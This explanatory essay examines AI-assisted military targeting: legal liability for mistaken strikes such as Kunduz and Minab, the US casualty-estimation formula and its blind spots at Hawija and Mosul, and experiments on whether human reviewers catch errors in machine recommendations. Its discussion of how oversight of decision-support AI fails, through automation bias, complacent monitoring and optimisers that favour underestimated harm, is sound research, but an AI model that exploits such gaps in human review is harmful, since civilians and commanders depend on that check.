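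A shortage of time excuses less than one might expect. The error went uncorrected in all three cases, although the F-15s were over the sandbank for about 40 minutes, the crews in Kabul watched for eight hours, and the Belgrade file existed for about three weeks. More time would help the colonel only if somebody used it to test the identification. If she spends the hours before dawn choosing a bomb, that will not help her learn about the phone. But a commander who has only seconds has a stronger excuse for not checking an assumption, unless the army's own choices caused the shortage of time.

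### Mistake of fact in criminal law

A mistake of fact is a wrong belief about the circumstances, such as who is in a building, rather than about the rules. Under Article 32 of the statute of the International Criminal Court, such a mistake excludes guilt only if it negates the mental element, meaning the intention or knowledge that the crime requires. If the colonel sincerely takes the baker for the rocket commander, she does not intend to attack a civilian, so she lacks the mental element of that war crime. The statute does not require her mistake to be reasonable, but judges are less likely to accept that she held a belief if the grounds for it were absurd.

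Other legal systems treat carelessness more strictly. In Galić, the Yugoslavia tribunal held that recklessness, meaning conscious disregard of a serious risk, was enough for the crime of attacking civilians, though negligence was not. In American courts-martial, an honest mistake can defeat a charge that requires specific intent, but for many other offences the mistake must also be reasonable. A colonel who saw a warning about phone records and ignored it might therefore have a defence to one charge but not to another.

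The Kunduz decision applied two tests. For the war crime, German law required direct intent to cause disproportionate harm, and Colonel K. had expected no civilian harm. For ordinary offences such as murder, the prosecutor relied on the strike's lawfulness under the law of war, and so had to consider what a commander could objectively have expected. The prosecutor also argued that even if Colonel K. should have anticipated several dozen civilian deaths, they would not have been out of all proportion to destroying the tankers and killing Taliban fighters. Many lawyers would dispute that, so the outcome could depend heavily on who weighs the civilian harm against the military advantage.

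A decision not to prosecute is thus weak evidence that the reliance was reasonable. It may mean only that the officer was sincere.

### Why a state can be responsible when nobody is guilty

State responsibility does not require a guilty mind. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a state responsible for everything its armed forces do, and liable to pay compensation for breaches if the case demands it. The UN International Law Commission's 2001 general rules attribute the conduct of all state organs to the state and contain no separate requirement of fault.

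The difference between individual criminal liability and state responsibility matters when each person knew only some of the facts. A prosecutor cannot convict a general by combining the navigation officer's bad method with a second officer's late doubt if the general knew of neither. In assessing the state's responsibility, both officers' conduct counts, as does the failure to keep the databases current. Together these may amount to a failure to do everything feasible to verify the target, even if no individual committed a crime.

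However, a state is not automatically in breach when its forces hit the wrong person. The duty to verify requires feasible steps, so the state may not have breached it if everybody took those steps and the error was still undetectable. How far an honest and reasonable mistake excuses a state that has attacked a civilian is disputed.

Even a clear breach may leave victims without a remedy and cost the responsible institution very little. Germany paid $5,000 each to the families of 91 people killed at Kunduz and to 11 injured people, without accepting a legal obligation. Relatives also sued. According to a summary by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2016), the Federal Court of Justice held that international law gives individuals no claim to damages, because such claims exist only between states. The victims could ask their own government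 to act for them, but it had no duty to do so. The court also held that Germany's law on compensation for official misconduct does not apply when German forces harm foreigners in armed conflict abroad. Germany's Constitutional Court later questioned this second holding but did not settle the point.

### Once somebody has reported an error

Suppose the colonel's system had a good record in her city, nobody knew that it treated a phone as still belonging to its first owner, and the file contained no report that the phone had been sold. An investigator following the reasoning in Kunduz would probably excuse her, because she used a source that had been reliable and nothing she could feasibly have checked contradicted it.

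A week later, an investigation finds that the dead man was a baker with a second-hand phone, and headquarters circulates the finding. Another colonel then receives a name from the same software, also based on phone records. This colonel knows from the finding to check who has the phone, and a reasonably well-informed commander would want to know that. The excuse that worked for the first colonel is therefore much weaker for the second.

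How much a known error should reduce a commander's trust in a system depends on what the error was. In a hypothetical review, staff recheck 20 names that depended on a phone record and find that six were wrong. They also recheck 20 that depended on drone footage of men carrying rockets, and find no mistakes. It would be unreasonable to keep accepting phone-based names without a further check, but the review gives no comparable reason to distrust the names based on footage. One confirmed error obliges somebody to find out whether the cause is likely to recur, but it does not make the whole system unusable, just as one bad report would not oblige an army to dismiss an informant.

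If headquarters knew of the flaw but never told the second colonel, she may still have an excuse. The headquarters staff do not, because they are among the people who plan attacks and they could have corrected the flaw.

A harder case is a headquarters that never looks for errors. It can truthfully report that it knows of none, and its lawyers may even see an advantage in that if knowledge brings legal risk. But the duty to verify includes seeking information, and the absence of known errors means little if nobody has investigated who the dead were. Testing before use addresses part of this problem, but only investigation after strikes can reveal how the system performed in that war. The established rules on command responsibility fit this failure imperfectly, because a faulty program is not a subordinate and Article 86 of the Protocol concerns superiors who had information about breaches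 by their subordinates and did not act.

On 28 February 2026 an American missile hit a primary school in Minab, Iran, beside a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, while the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) gave a figure of at least 175. According to The New York Times (2026), a preliminary military inquiry found that officers at US Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Just Security explained that the agency had labelled the building a military target because it had once been part of the base. Satellite images showed that between 2013 and 2016 the building had been fenced off, painted in bright colours and given playgrounds.

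As in Belgrade, the commanders acted on another agency's wrong data, but this time they had reportedly been warned. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) says three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development software contained repeated alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". If this is right, the software gave officials a reason to doubt the data and they disregarded it. An attacker planning the opening day of a war also usually has more time to look at a recent photograph than Colonel K. had.

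Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. In September the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike on the school was a war crime (Le Poidevin, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, 2026). Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) added that the investigators considered American forces reckless. Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026) says the mission classed the strike as an "indiscriminate attack" and rejected the possibility that a missile meant for the base had hit the school by accident. Aiming at the building is consistent with mistaking it for a military one, so the finding of recklessness separates this conclusion from the committee's view of Belgrade.

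"Reasonable grounds to believe" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply, and the mission's finding is not a conviction. AI's role is also unsettled. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school site as a target. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October, although members of Congress had demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). Until the findings are published, commanders elsewhere cannot learn whether the label, the recommendation or the ignored alerts should change how they use similar systems.

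### The standard missing from Australian doctrine

An army may want its commanders to be diligent without having told them what diligence requires. A 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development website, describes a hypothetical commander who receives a recommendation from an ally's model at 2.47 am. The model's confidence is 0.94, and the commander has 90 seconds to decide. The commander has never met the people who built the intelligence picture, and asks a legal officer whether they are working to the ally's standard or their own. According to the article, published Australian doctrine has not yet set out the standard for that decision.

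The reasonable commander standard still applies, as the article accepts, but commanders lack a procedure for meeting it with a tool they neither built nor can fully audit. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", and British policy "appropriate human oversight", but neither phrase specifies which checks an officer should make. The standard is harder to meet with an ally's system, because the allied staff who know its past errors may be outside the commander's chain of command.

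The article proposes procedures that units could try before doctrine is updated. An operator would read out the recommendation, its confidence score, the model's identity and the origin of its data, and the commander would acknowledge each. A second officer would have to approve strikes above a set level of risk. The legal officer would ask whether evidence independent of the AI shows that the target is lawful. After a strike, the unit would record which model it had used and what it had checked, and a higher headquarters would collect the records. This last proposal would help later commanders most, because it could warn other units about one unit's mistake.

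Operators would also flag a recommendation if the training data were suspect or the model had recently changed. The flag would change the documentation the unit had to complete and the threshold for reviewing the strike afterwards, but it would not stop the strike. If the reports about Minab are accurate, planners there already had warnings they could ignore, so a flag would protect civilians better if somebody had to resolve it before the attack.

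## How far a casualty estimate can be trusted

The attackers in Belgrade, Kabul and Minab were wrong about who or what they were hitting. A commander can also be right about the target but badly wrong about how many civilians the strike will kill. Even if the man on the third floor runs the rocket crews, the colonel needs to know where the forecast of four deaths came from.

The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's instruction *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) is a detailed public account of how staff produce casualty estimates. A classified version has since replaced it. Other armies have similar procedures. France's joint doctrine centre, CICDE (2014), describes the French procedure as a tool to support decisions rather than a restrictive framework.

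### From the bomb to the number

Under the American instruction, an analyst works through up to five levels and stops at the first one that gives a "low" result. The analyst first confirms that somebody has identified the target, then draws a boundary around it at a distance that allows for almost any non-nuclear weapon in the American inventory. If there are no civilians or civilian buildings inside the boundary, the estimate is low. Otherwise the analyst tries smaller boundaries, first for guided weapons in general and then for a particular warhead and fuze. The distance from the target to the boundary, called the collateral effects radius, combines the reach of the weapon's most dangerous effect, usually flying fragments, with an allowance for errors in locating the target and delivering the weapon.

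A low result still leaves some risk of injury. At the first three levels, it means that a person outside the boundary, standing unprotected in a summer uniform on open ground, has less than a 10 per cent chance of a serious wound. At the fourth level, the analyst considers how the neighbouring buildings are built, and a low result means less than 1 per cent structural damage from the blast.

Staff also look for ways to shrink the area at risk. They can set the fuze to detonate the bomb underground or inside the target, which stops most fragments but can throw up debris from the crater. An explosion in the air does less damage to buildings but is more dangerous for people in the street. Most fragments fly forward, so staff can also choose the direction of attack. They can move the aiming point too, or account for a wall that shields the neighbours.

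If civilian buildings remain inside the boundary after all this, the analyst reaches the fifth level and estimates casualties:

casualties = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × (people per 1,000 square feet) × casualty factor

The number of people comes from a regional table with separate figures for day, night and special events in each type of building. The casualty factor for people indoors is 1 if any part of their building lies in the inner half of the radius, and 0.25 if the building touches only the outer half.

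Suppose the colonel considers bombing the garage where the crews keep their rockets, which is next to a five-storey apartment block. Each floor measures 60 feet by 40, for a total of 12,000 square feet, half of it inside the radius. The table gives 2.5 people per 1,000 square feet at night, or 15 people in the affected half. Because the block touches only the outer half of the radius, the analyst multiplies by 0.25 to get 3.75, which rounds up to 4 casualties. By day, with one person per 1,000 square feet, the result is 1.5, which rounds up to 2.

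The analyst then compares both figures with the casualty cut-off value. If the cut-off is three, the strike gets the label "day attack only". If the estimate exceeded the cut-off at every hour, the decision would go to the defence secretary or the president under the American rules, unless they had delegated it.

Two analysts who follow these steps should get the same answer, which is one of the method's purposes. But a small change in the inputs can change the answer sharply. If the aiming point moves a metre and one corner of the block enters the inner half of the radius, the factor becomes 1 and the estimate rises from 4 to 15, although the danger to the residents has hardly changed. Errors in occupancy also cause proportional errors in the estimate. If twice as many people live in the block as the table suggests, the estimate should be about twice as high.

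### What the formula leaves out

The garage is full of rockets, but the formula does not account for them exploding. The Joint Chiefs of Staff excluded secondary explosions, which occur when a bomb sets off material at the target, because nobody could consistently measure or predict them. They asked commanders to keep the additional risk in mind. The method also excludes bombs that malfunction and people whose presence staff cannot predict, such as passers-by and drivers. It does not account separately for debris thrown by the blast, although operations had shown this to be a significant hazard.

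A table based on ordinary habits may also miss people sheltering in unexpected places. It may show a school as nearly empty at night when, in a war, several displaced families are sleeping there. Staff can replace the table's figure with current observations, but under the instruction, the refined estimate is valid only while those observations remain current.

The estimate also leaves out later illness from damaged water or power supplies. Toxic clouds and floods from broken dams are indirect dangers too, but other agencies model them and analysts add the results to the total. The omissions therefore reflect choices about what to model as well as limits on what anyone can predict.

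These exclusions do not apply in law. A commander who knows that the garage contains rockets cannot treat the estimate of four as all the harm she expects just because the worksheet omits them. The instruction itself warns staff never to present the result as a precise "casualty count".

### Hawija: an expected toll of zero

On the night of 2–3 June 2015, two Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State car-bomb factory in the Iraqi city of Hawija. The planners expected no civilian deaths. At least 70 civilians died, according to a minister's letter to the lower house of the Dutch parliament. PAX, a Dutch peace organisation that has researched the strike since 2021, puts the toll at 85 or more.

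The Commissie van onderzoek wapeninzet Hawija (2025), the Dutch commission of inquiry into the strike, reconstructed how the estimate reached zero. American staff first proposed five bombs of the 500-pound class. The estimate for that plan was rated "high" because it exceeded the coalition's cut-off value of zero. The staff then changed the plan to one bomb of that class and five smaller ones that produce fewer fragments. The estimate fell to one death, a guard, for a strike by day and none for a strike at night.

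The chief of targets at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, later defended this work in emails that The Intercept (2022) found among released Pentagon files. The chief wrote that staff had "spent hours working and reworking this target" and that the result was "perfectly accurate". That was true in a narrow sense, since the staff had apparently applied the method correctly and the method excludes secondary explosions. But the factory reportedly held more than 18,000 kilograms of explosives. The one large bomb failed to explode, but a small one struck a fraction of a second later, followed by an explosion bigger than any the pilots had seen. Changing the bombs had lowered the estimate but had not removed the main danger, which was a secondary explosion.

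The chief of targets argued that nobody could have predicted an explosion of that size. Analysts had detected home-made explosives at the site about six times, but the briefing papers gave no quantities. One of the pilots was surprised that Islamic State had put so much in one place, when spreading it out would have been safer. Sarah Yager of Human Rights Watch replied that even if planners could not predict the effects of a secondary explosion, they could know that explosives were present and roughly how large a blast might be. Yager's argument is stronger, because staff who knew they were bombing an explosives factory had little reason to forecast zero, even if an honest forecast might still have been far too low.

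The Dutch had few ways to discover the problem. According to Just Security, the inquiry found that they had no intelligence of their own on the target and could not verify what the Americans gave them. The detachment commander told the commission that if the Americans considered a target good enough, the Netherlands would carry out the attack. The CIA had noted a risk of collateral damage because of the residential neighbourhood next to the site. But a Dutch officer with the power to refuse the mission remembered no homes within a few hundred metres, and a pilot learned where the residential areas were only from the assessment after the strike.

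Even so, Dutch officers insisted on moving the planned attack from nine in the evening, when people go outdoors to cool off, to around midnight. This was a sensible precaution for passers-by, whom the formula leaves out. It shows that officers can question an ally's estimate where they understand what might be wrong with it. Nobody had told them the quantity of explosives or given them a clear picture of the neighbourhood, so they had little basis for questioning the rest.

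The formula does not count some of the harm that continued after the explosion. Of 119 civilians whom PAX and its partners interviewed, at least 108 had lost their source of income. The interviewers chose people whom the strike had harmed, so the proportion cannot be applied to Hawija as a whole. Damage to the electricity network also reduced access to clean water, according to research that The Intercept cites.

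The American instruction described above dates from December 2015, six months after Hawija. Its list of changes mentions lessons from the campaign against Islamic State, but the instruction still excludes secondary explosions.

### Mosul: people nobody had counted

On 17 March 2017, a coalition aircraft dropped one guided bomb on a building in Mosul's al-Jadida district to kill two snipers who were firing at Iraqi troops. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *ISIS Explosives Contributed to 105 Civilian Deaths in March Airstrike*, 137 civilians were sheltering on the lower floors, and neither the Iraqi nor the coalition forces knew they were there. Any casualty estimate for that building would presumably have been zero, but at least 105 civilians died. Investigators found that the bomb had set off explosives Islamic State had planted in the building, which caused far more damage than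 the bomb alone could have.

Connecticut Public's *Pentagon Blames 105 Civilian Deaths From Mosul Strike On 'Secondary Explosion'* (2017) covers a Pentagon report which concluded that American personnel "could not have predicted" that the civilians were inside. This defence is easier to accept for the explosives than the similar defence of Hawija, because an ordinary building gives less warning than a bomb factory. The conclusion about the civilians needs more care, because families in a city under attack often hide on lower floors, where aircraft cannot see them. Perhaps nobody could have known that this particular building was full, but planners could have known that some of the buildings they bombed would contain such families. For a building that nobody had been able to check, a sound forecast would have included some probability of many deaths.

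On 22 March 2016, Dutch aircraft bombed a building on Mosul University's grounds that the coalition believed was an Islamic State headquarters. The planners expected no civilian harm, and no secondary explosion was reported. The Dutch defence staff's *Onderzoeksrapport 'Mosul'* (2026) concluded that seven people had probably died: two men, four women and a child. The intelligence and the casualty estimate both dated from 1 February, seven weeks before the strike. That was within the coalition's limit, according to Just Security's *The Netherlands Sets New Path for Investigating Evidence of Civilian Harm*. By the day of the attack, two families were in the building, moving out to escape nearby bombing.

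The defence staff found no fault with how Dutch personnel had followed the procedures, but recommended that planners of future missions consider the time between the last intelligence update and the attack. The case suggests that meeting a time limit is weak evidence that an estimate is reliable, particularly if the limit allows a seven-week gap in a city where people are fleeing from one building to another.

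### What AI can add

Software helps most with the steps that are already calculations. An analyst might compare three or four combinations of bomb, fuze, aiming point and direction of attack, while a program can test thousands and find one that destroys the garage with less risk to the block. It can also revise the estimate when a drone films a family arriving with suitcases. Such a revision would have been useful at Mosul University, but no one was watching the building.

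Live data can make the occupancy figure more current, but part of it is still a guess. Israeli forces reportedly used mobile phones in Gaza to infer how many people were present. This method misses small children, people whose batteries have run out during a power cut, and people who switch off their phones because they fear surveillance. The software has to multiply the number of phones to estimate the number of residents, and a multiplier measured before the war may be wrong after months of displacement. A drone can count the people who enter while it is watching, but not those who were already in the basement. Machine learning might help to predict which buildings contain explosives, but only if there are records of what earlier buildings actually contained.

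Faster weapon matching can lead a commander to rely on a casualty estimate that is too low. Suppose ten plans of attack would each kill four civilians, but the estimates are wrong by up to two in either direction, with a different error for each plan. A program that picks the lowest estimate will usually choose one close to two, because it selects the plan whose harm it underestimates most. The problem gets worse as the program searches more plans. The American staff at Hawija spent hours changing bombs until they reached a permitted result, and software could do the same in seconds. An army could guard against this by having a second team estimate the chosen plan's casualties again from separate data.

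Software can also make old information look new. If it recalculates the colonel's estimate every minute from a six-week-old survey, the display may show tonight's date beside the estimate of four. She needs the date of the oldest observation on which the result heavily depends. How old is too old varies with the information, so a count of residents may be inadequate after a week even if a year-old floor plan is still adequate for the size of the building.

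### Two estimates of three deaths

Suppose two strikes are each expected to kill three civilians on average. In the first, three people always sleep in a room beside the target, and the bomb will almost certainly kill them. In the second, the building next door is usually empty, but 15 people shelter in its basement one night in five, and the bomb would kill them all. The second strike therefore has an 80 per cent chance of killing no civilians and a 20 per cent chance of killing 15, which gives an average of three.

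A display that shows only "3" hides a difference that should change what the commander does. In the first case, another look at the building will not save anyone, although a different weapon or hour might. In the second, staff can find out whether the basement is occupied. Over 100 such strikes, attacking without checking would kill about 300 people in either case. If staff could check the basement reliably and postponed the attack whenever they found people there, they would postpone about 20 strikes in the second case, and the rest would kill nobody. A less reliable check that found the people before 12 of those 20 strikes would reduce the deaths to about 120. Without the range, the commander cannot judge how many lives a check might save, and so whether the duty to take feasible precautions requires one.

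The range also matters when the commander weighs harm against advantage. The Protocol refers to harm that "may be expected" without saying whether this means the average or the most likely result. In the second case, the average is three deaths but the most likely result is zero, and an officer could honestly brief her with either number. If three deaths would be acceptable for this target and 15 would be plainly excessive, she also needs to know that there is a one-in-five chance of 15. Almost every air strike carries a remote chance of disaster, so she cannot refuse a strike for that reason alone, but one in five is far from remote.

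Rare disasters are especially easy to miss in an average. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that bombing a weapons store will set off an explosion that kills 85 people. Leaving out this risk lowers the expected toll of one strike by only 0.85 deaths. But an army that bombs 100 of these stores should expect about one such explosion.

The commander also needs the assumptions behind the estimate so that she knows what to check. If the analyst assumed the basement is empty, somebody can watch the entrance at dusk. If the estimate depends on the bomb exploding inside the garage, she can ask what happens if it lands in the yard. The 2015 instruction required staff to tell commanders about the assumptions, errors and uncertainties behind their measures to reduce harm. A display that shows the colonel only the number 4 leaves out information that this American doctrine required human analysts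 to provide.

### Is a consistent estimate better than a guess?

Defenders of the method point out that the alternative is usually an officer's hunch. A standard procedure makes staff look for nearby schools and consider smaller bombs, and it gives similar results in similar cases. Just Security's *Avoiding Collateral Damage on the Battlefield* argues that concentrating on failed strikes is misleading because it overlooks the attacks in which precautions worked. According to Defense Daily, the Pentagon describes its process as rigorous and says it routinely updates the method with analysis of weapons and strikes. The 2015 instruction noted that most incidents of collateral damage resulted from misidentified targets, which a better casualty formula would not have prevented.

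Critics answer that the procedure can make weak information look precise. In a debate, a member of the Dutch House of Representatives described the planning for Hawija as a "paper reality" and suggested that staff had kept calculating until they reached a casualty estimate of zero. Annie Shiel of the Center for Civilians in Conflict told The Intercept it was "stunning" that the method ignored secondary explosions, especially for an explosives factory.

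The two sides disagree partly because they have different uses of the estimate in mind. Suppose three times as many people live in the apartment block as the table suggests. The analyst may then estimate 12 deaths from a large bomb and 4 from a small one, when the real figures are 36 and 12. Both estimates are badly wrong, but they still help the commander take a precaution by choosing the small bomb. When she judges whether the harm would be excessive, however, the difference between 4 and 12 deaths may decide the answer. A consistent estimate can therefore be trusted more for comparing weapons than for predicting how many people will die. Consistency does not help with the explosives at Hawija, since a smaller bomb could also set them off.

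The disagreement would be easier to resolve if armies routinely compared their estimates with actual casualties, but none appears to have published such a comparison across a large number of strikes. The best available figure is about how militaries look for harm after a strike. An internal American review quoted by Just Security found that assessments based on aerial video had missed civilian casualties in 19 of 21 cases where investigators on the ground later found them.

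Missed deaths would make an army's estimates look more accurate than they were. In a hypothetical set of 100 strikes that were each expected to kill no civilians, 21 kill civilians. If the army checks only video from the air and misses 19 of those 21, it will record that its estimates were right 98 times, when they were right only 79 times. The 21 cases in the American review were probably not typical of all strikes, so the real proportion missed could be different. But an army that relies on such video has little evidence that an estimate of zero was correct.

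A useful comparison would begin with a random sample of strikes, including those nobody has complained about, which would also answer the defenders' objection that critics look only at failures. Before each attack, staff would record the full range of possible death tolls, the age of the data and the main assumptions. Afterwards, investigators would visit the site where they could, and otherwise use hospital records, local media and interviews. If staff had forecast a 20 per cent chance of 15 deaths for each of 50 strikes, about ten strikes should have caused 15 deaths. If 25 did, staff had underestimated the danger. An army could also run the new software and the older procedure on the same strikes and see which came closer to the actual death tolls.

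The model might overestimate the danger in some cases and underestimate it in others. According to a proposal reported by Defense Daily, recalibrating the model could correct the underestimates and give commanders more freedom where it overestimates. Overestimates are harder to find because commanders tend to refuse strikes with high estimates, which leaves no death toll to compare with the estimate. Investigators could partly solve this by watching some of the buildings that were spared and counting the people present at the hour proposed for the strike.

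Armies would also have to accept evidence that contradicts their first assessment. In 2017, Airwars told US Central Command that the Mosul University strike might have killed civilians, and the command judged the report not credible. Dutch investigators later visited the site, interviewed witnesses and relatives, and sent the command their main findings. According to Defensiestaf, the command replied in September 2025 that it was keeping its original assessment. If the command compared its estimates with its own records, it would presumably still count the forecast of zero civilian casualties as correct.

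## Whether human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes

A wrong target recommendation or casualty estimate does no harm if somebody notices it before the attack, and all three views rely to some degree on that happening. Several experiments, some on soldiers and officer cadets, have tested how people respond to a machine's advice.

### Following, overlooking and refusing

Automation bias can produce two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, as the colonel would if she bombed the baker because the system lists him as the rocket commander. An error of omission is missing something because the machine did not flag it. Suppose the map normally marks buildings where children live, but this block is unmarked because a family arrived only yesterday. The staff make an error of omission if the missing mark leads them to skip the drone footage. Algorithm aversion, the opposite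 of automation bias, is the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is better than one's own judgement.

Armed forces have killed people by trusting automated systems too much and by trusting them too little. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) blames a chain of human and machine failures. The Patriot's automated tracking and its equipment for telling friendly aircraft from enemy missiles both failed, and the organisation habitually defaulted to automated settings.

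American sailors made the reverse mistake in 1988, when the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output. More scepticism might have saved the airmen in 2003 but would not have helped the passengers in 1988, so reviewers need to be able to tell good output from bad, not just trust machines less.

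### Random advice about whom to kill

The most alarming results come from *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). In two experiments, 558 people played drone operators. In each of 12 trials, they saw eight grey images for about two-thirds of a second each, all marked with either an enemy or a civilian symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall which it had carried. A robot gave an answer, and the participant answered again before choosing whether to fire a missile. The robot's answers were random, but participants were not told this.

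When the robot disagreed, people reversed their answer 58 per cent of the time in the laboratory experiment and 67 per cent in the online one. The accuracy of their answers fell from 72 to 54 per cent in the laboratory and from 65 to 41 per cent online. Participants had heard at the start that the robot could make mistakes. In the online experiment, people changed their minds almost as often when a plain text box disagreed with them as when a talking humanoid did, so the robot's humanlike appearance was not the main cause.

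People who kept their answer after the robot agreed also became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale, although its agreement was no evidence that they were right. In a headquarters, an analyst's certainty may come partly from the machine's score, and the commander may then mistake it for a separate opinion.

People showed some signs of resisting the machine. They changed their minds less often when their first answer had been right, and they were more reluctant to change an answer from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian, which is consistent with the law's presumption of civilian status.

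The participants were students and online volunteers, and Holbrook and colleagues did not try to imitate real target identification. Once the symbol had gone, participants had only a faint memory to check the robot's opinion against. An analyst with a file of drone footage is much better placed to check a machine's opinion.

### Cadets at West Point

Horowitz and Kahn had earlier surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, using an aircraft-recognition task. People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

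In May 2025 Kahn and her co-authors gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, 45 per cent of those invited. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the older survey who had been to university and were no older than 25. Each participant judged whether ten aircraft were friendly or enemy from the shape of their wings and tails, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and made the advice right or wrong at random. Participants could then keep their first answer or change it.

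The main analysis covers the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft's shape against a guide.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed to a wrong AI answer, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Changed to a wrong AI answer, as a share of easier rounds in which the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row comes from a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. Its margins of error run from 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for the cadets and from 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the public. On this evidence, wrong advice misled the cadets about half as often as the public.

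The reason for the gap is less clear. With two possible answers, 52 per cent is barely better than chance, and somebody who is guessing has good reason to take advice. But the gap remained after the adjustment for practice scores, so skill at the task does not seem to explain all of it. West Point teaches its cadets about AI, but background in AI made no significant difference in the model, which counts against that teaching as an explanation. The researchers accept that they cannot prove training was the cause. The public had also answered earlier, in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

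The 8.3 per cent figure understates how many of the machine's errors the cadets missed. A cadet who had already misidentified the aircraft, and then received wrong advice that agreed, had no answer to change and so did not count as biased. If the cadets were as accurate in the easier rounds as in practice, they began with the wrong answer about 23 times in 100 and switched to it about eight times more. Roughly 31 of every 100 wrong recommendations would then have got past them, which means they would have caught about 70 per cent with the aircraft in plain view.

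Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of the easier AI rounds, and conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias. This figure looks much too high. The cadets had 516 such rounds, and the advice was right in about half of them, or roughly 258. Their practice scores suggest they started with a wrong answer in only about 60 of those, yet the researchers count 229 rejections. The count apparently includes cadets who were right from the start and kept their answer. The study is good evidence about errors of commission but weak evidence about aversion.

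The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was supposedly well tested, whether it was a person or an algorithm. The researchers see this trust as well placed. It often would be in real life, but in the experiment the supposedly well-tested adviser was no more accurate than the other. An army that exaggerates how well it has tested a system could therefore lead its officers to rely on the system more.

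### Soldiers who preferred the human analyst

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, comes closest to real targeting. It reports the experiments, described earlier, in which Israeli military personnel showed aversion to a replica of a real system. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky gives more detail about what is apparently the same study, which he conducted with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from a decision support system, but more detailed information removed the difference. Shereshevsky says the team found no evidence of automation bias, though neither he nor the abstract of *Black Box Warfare* gives the size of any effect.

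The researchers do not seem to have assumed this result. The University of Haifa's project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, left open whether personnel would defer more to the machine because it seemed objective, or less because of its limitations and doubts about who would be held responsible for its errors.

This is strong evidence against the idea that soldiers automatically trust a machine over a person. It is weaker evidence that they catch the machine's mistakes, because the reported results compare AI and human sources, not correct and incorrect recommendations. Officers might, for example, approve 60 per cent of AI recommendations and 70 per cent of human ones, yet approve incorrect recommendations as readily as correct ones. Equal approval rates would not show good judgement either, since an officer can trust both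 sources too much.

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, describes an Australian experiment in which 81 officer cadets played a gunner protecting a patrol. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds and clicked to shoot if the person on screen showed hostile intent. Some clips carried labels like those of object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels had a statistically significant effect on whether the cadets made the right decision.

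Dobos and colleagues think the cadets relied on what they saw rather than on the labels. The researchers had warned them that labels might be wrong, which may have led some to ignore them. Relying on what they saw helped when a label was wrong, but in one set of clips the cadets made far more mistakes when the person held a camera than when he held a rifle, and correct labels did not detectably reduce these mistakes. With only 81 participants, the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect of the labels.

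### What helps a reviewer notice

The experiments differ in too many ways to compare cleanly, but whether participants could check the evidence probably explains much of the difference in results. Holbrook's participants could not look at the symbol again, and they usually deferred to the machine. The West Point cadets could compare the wings with a guide, and the Australians could see the rifle. Analysts are therefore likely to catch more errors in footage than in patterns of phone calls.

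Time pressure matters, but its effect in targeting has not been measured. Horowitz and Kahn accept from other research that tight deadlines make automation bias more likely. The West Point study used two time limits but reported no separate effect for them. Holbrook's participants had unlimited time before giving their first answer and the robot still changed their minds, so extra time seems to help little when a reviewer has nothing to examine.

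These three experiments differ from practice even more in workload. Participants made ten or twelve decisions each, while a reviewer in a busy headquarters might be on the 150th name at four in the morning, after a week in which the machine has seldom been visibly wrong. In *From Reliability to Fit*, Pfaff (2026) warns that attention may fade when people do little except monitor a display. Pfaff also relays an argument by the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop watching it. Some evidence supports this explanation. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied.

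Civilians may still be safer with the more accurate system, even if its reviewers catch fewer mistakes. Suppose one system is wrong ten times in 100 and alert reviewers catch six of the errors, while a better system is wrong twice in 100 and complacent reviewers catch neither. Four errors remain with the worse system and two with the better one. But the better system has no effective human check, so if the rocket crews change their habits and its errors rise to 15 in 100, the reviewers will not be looking for them.

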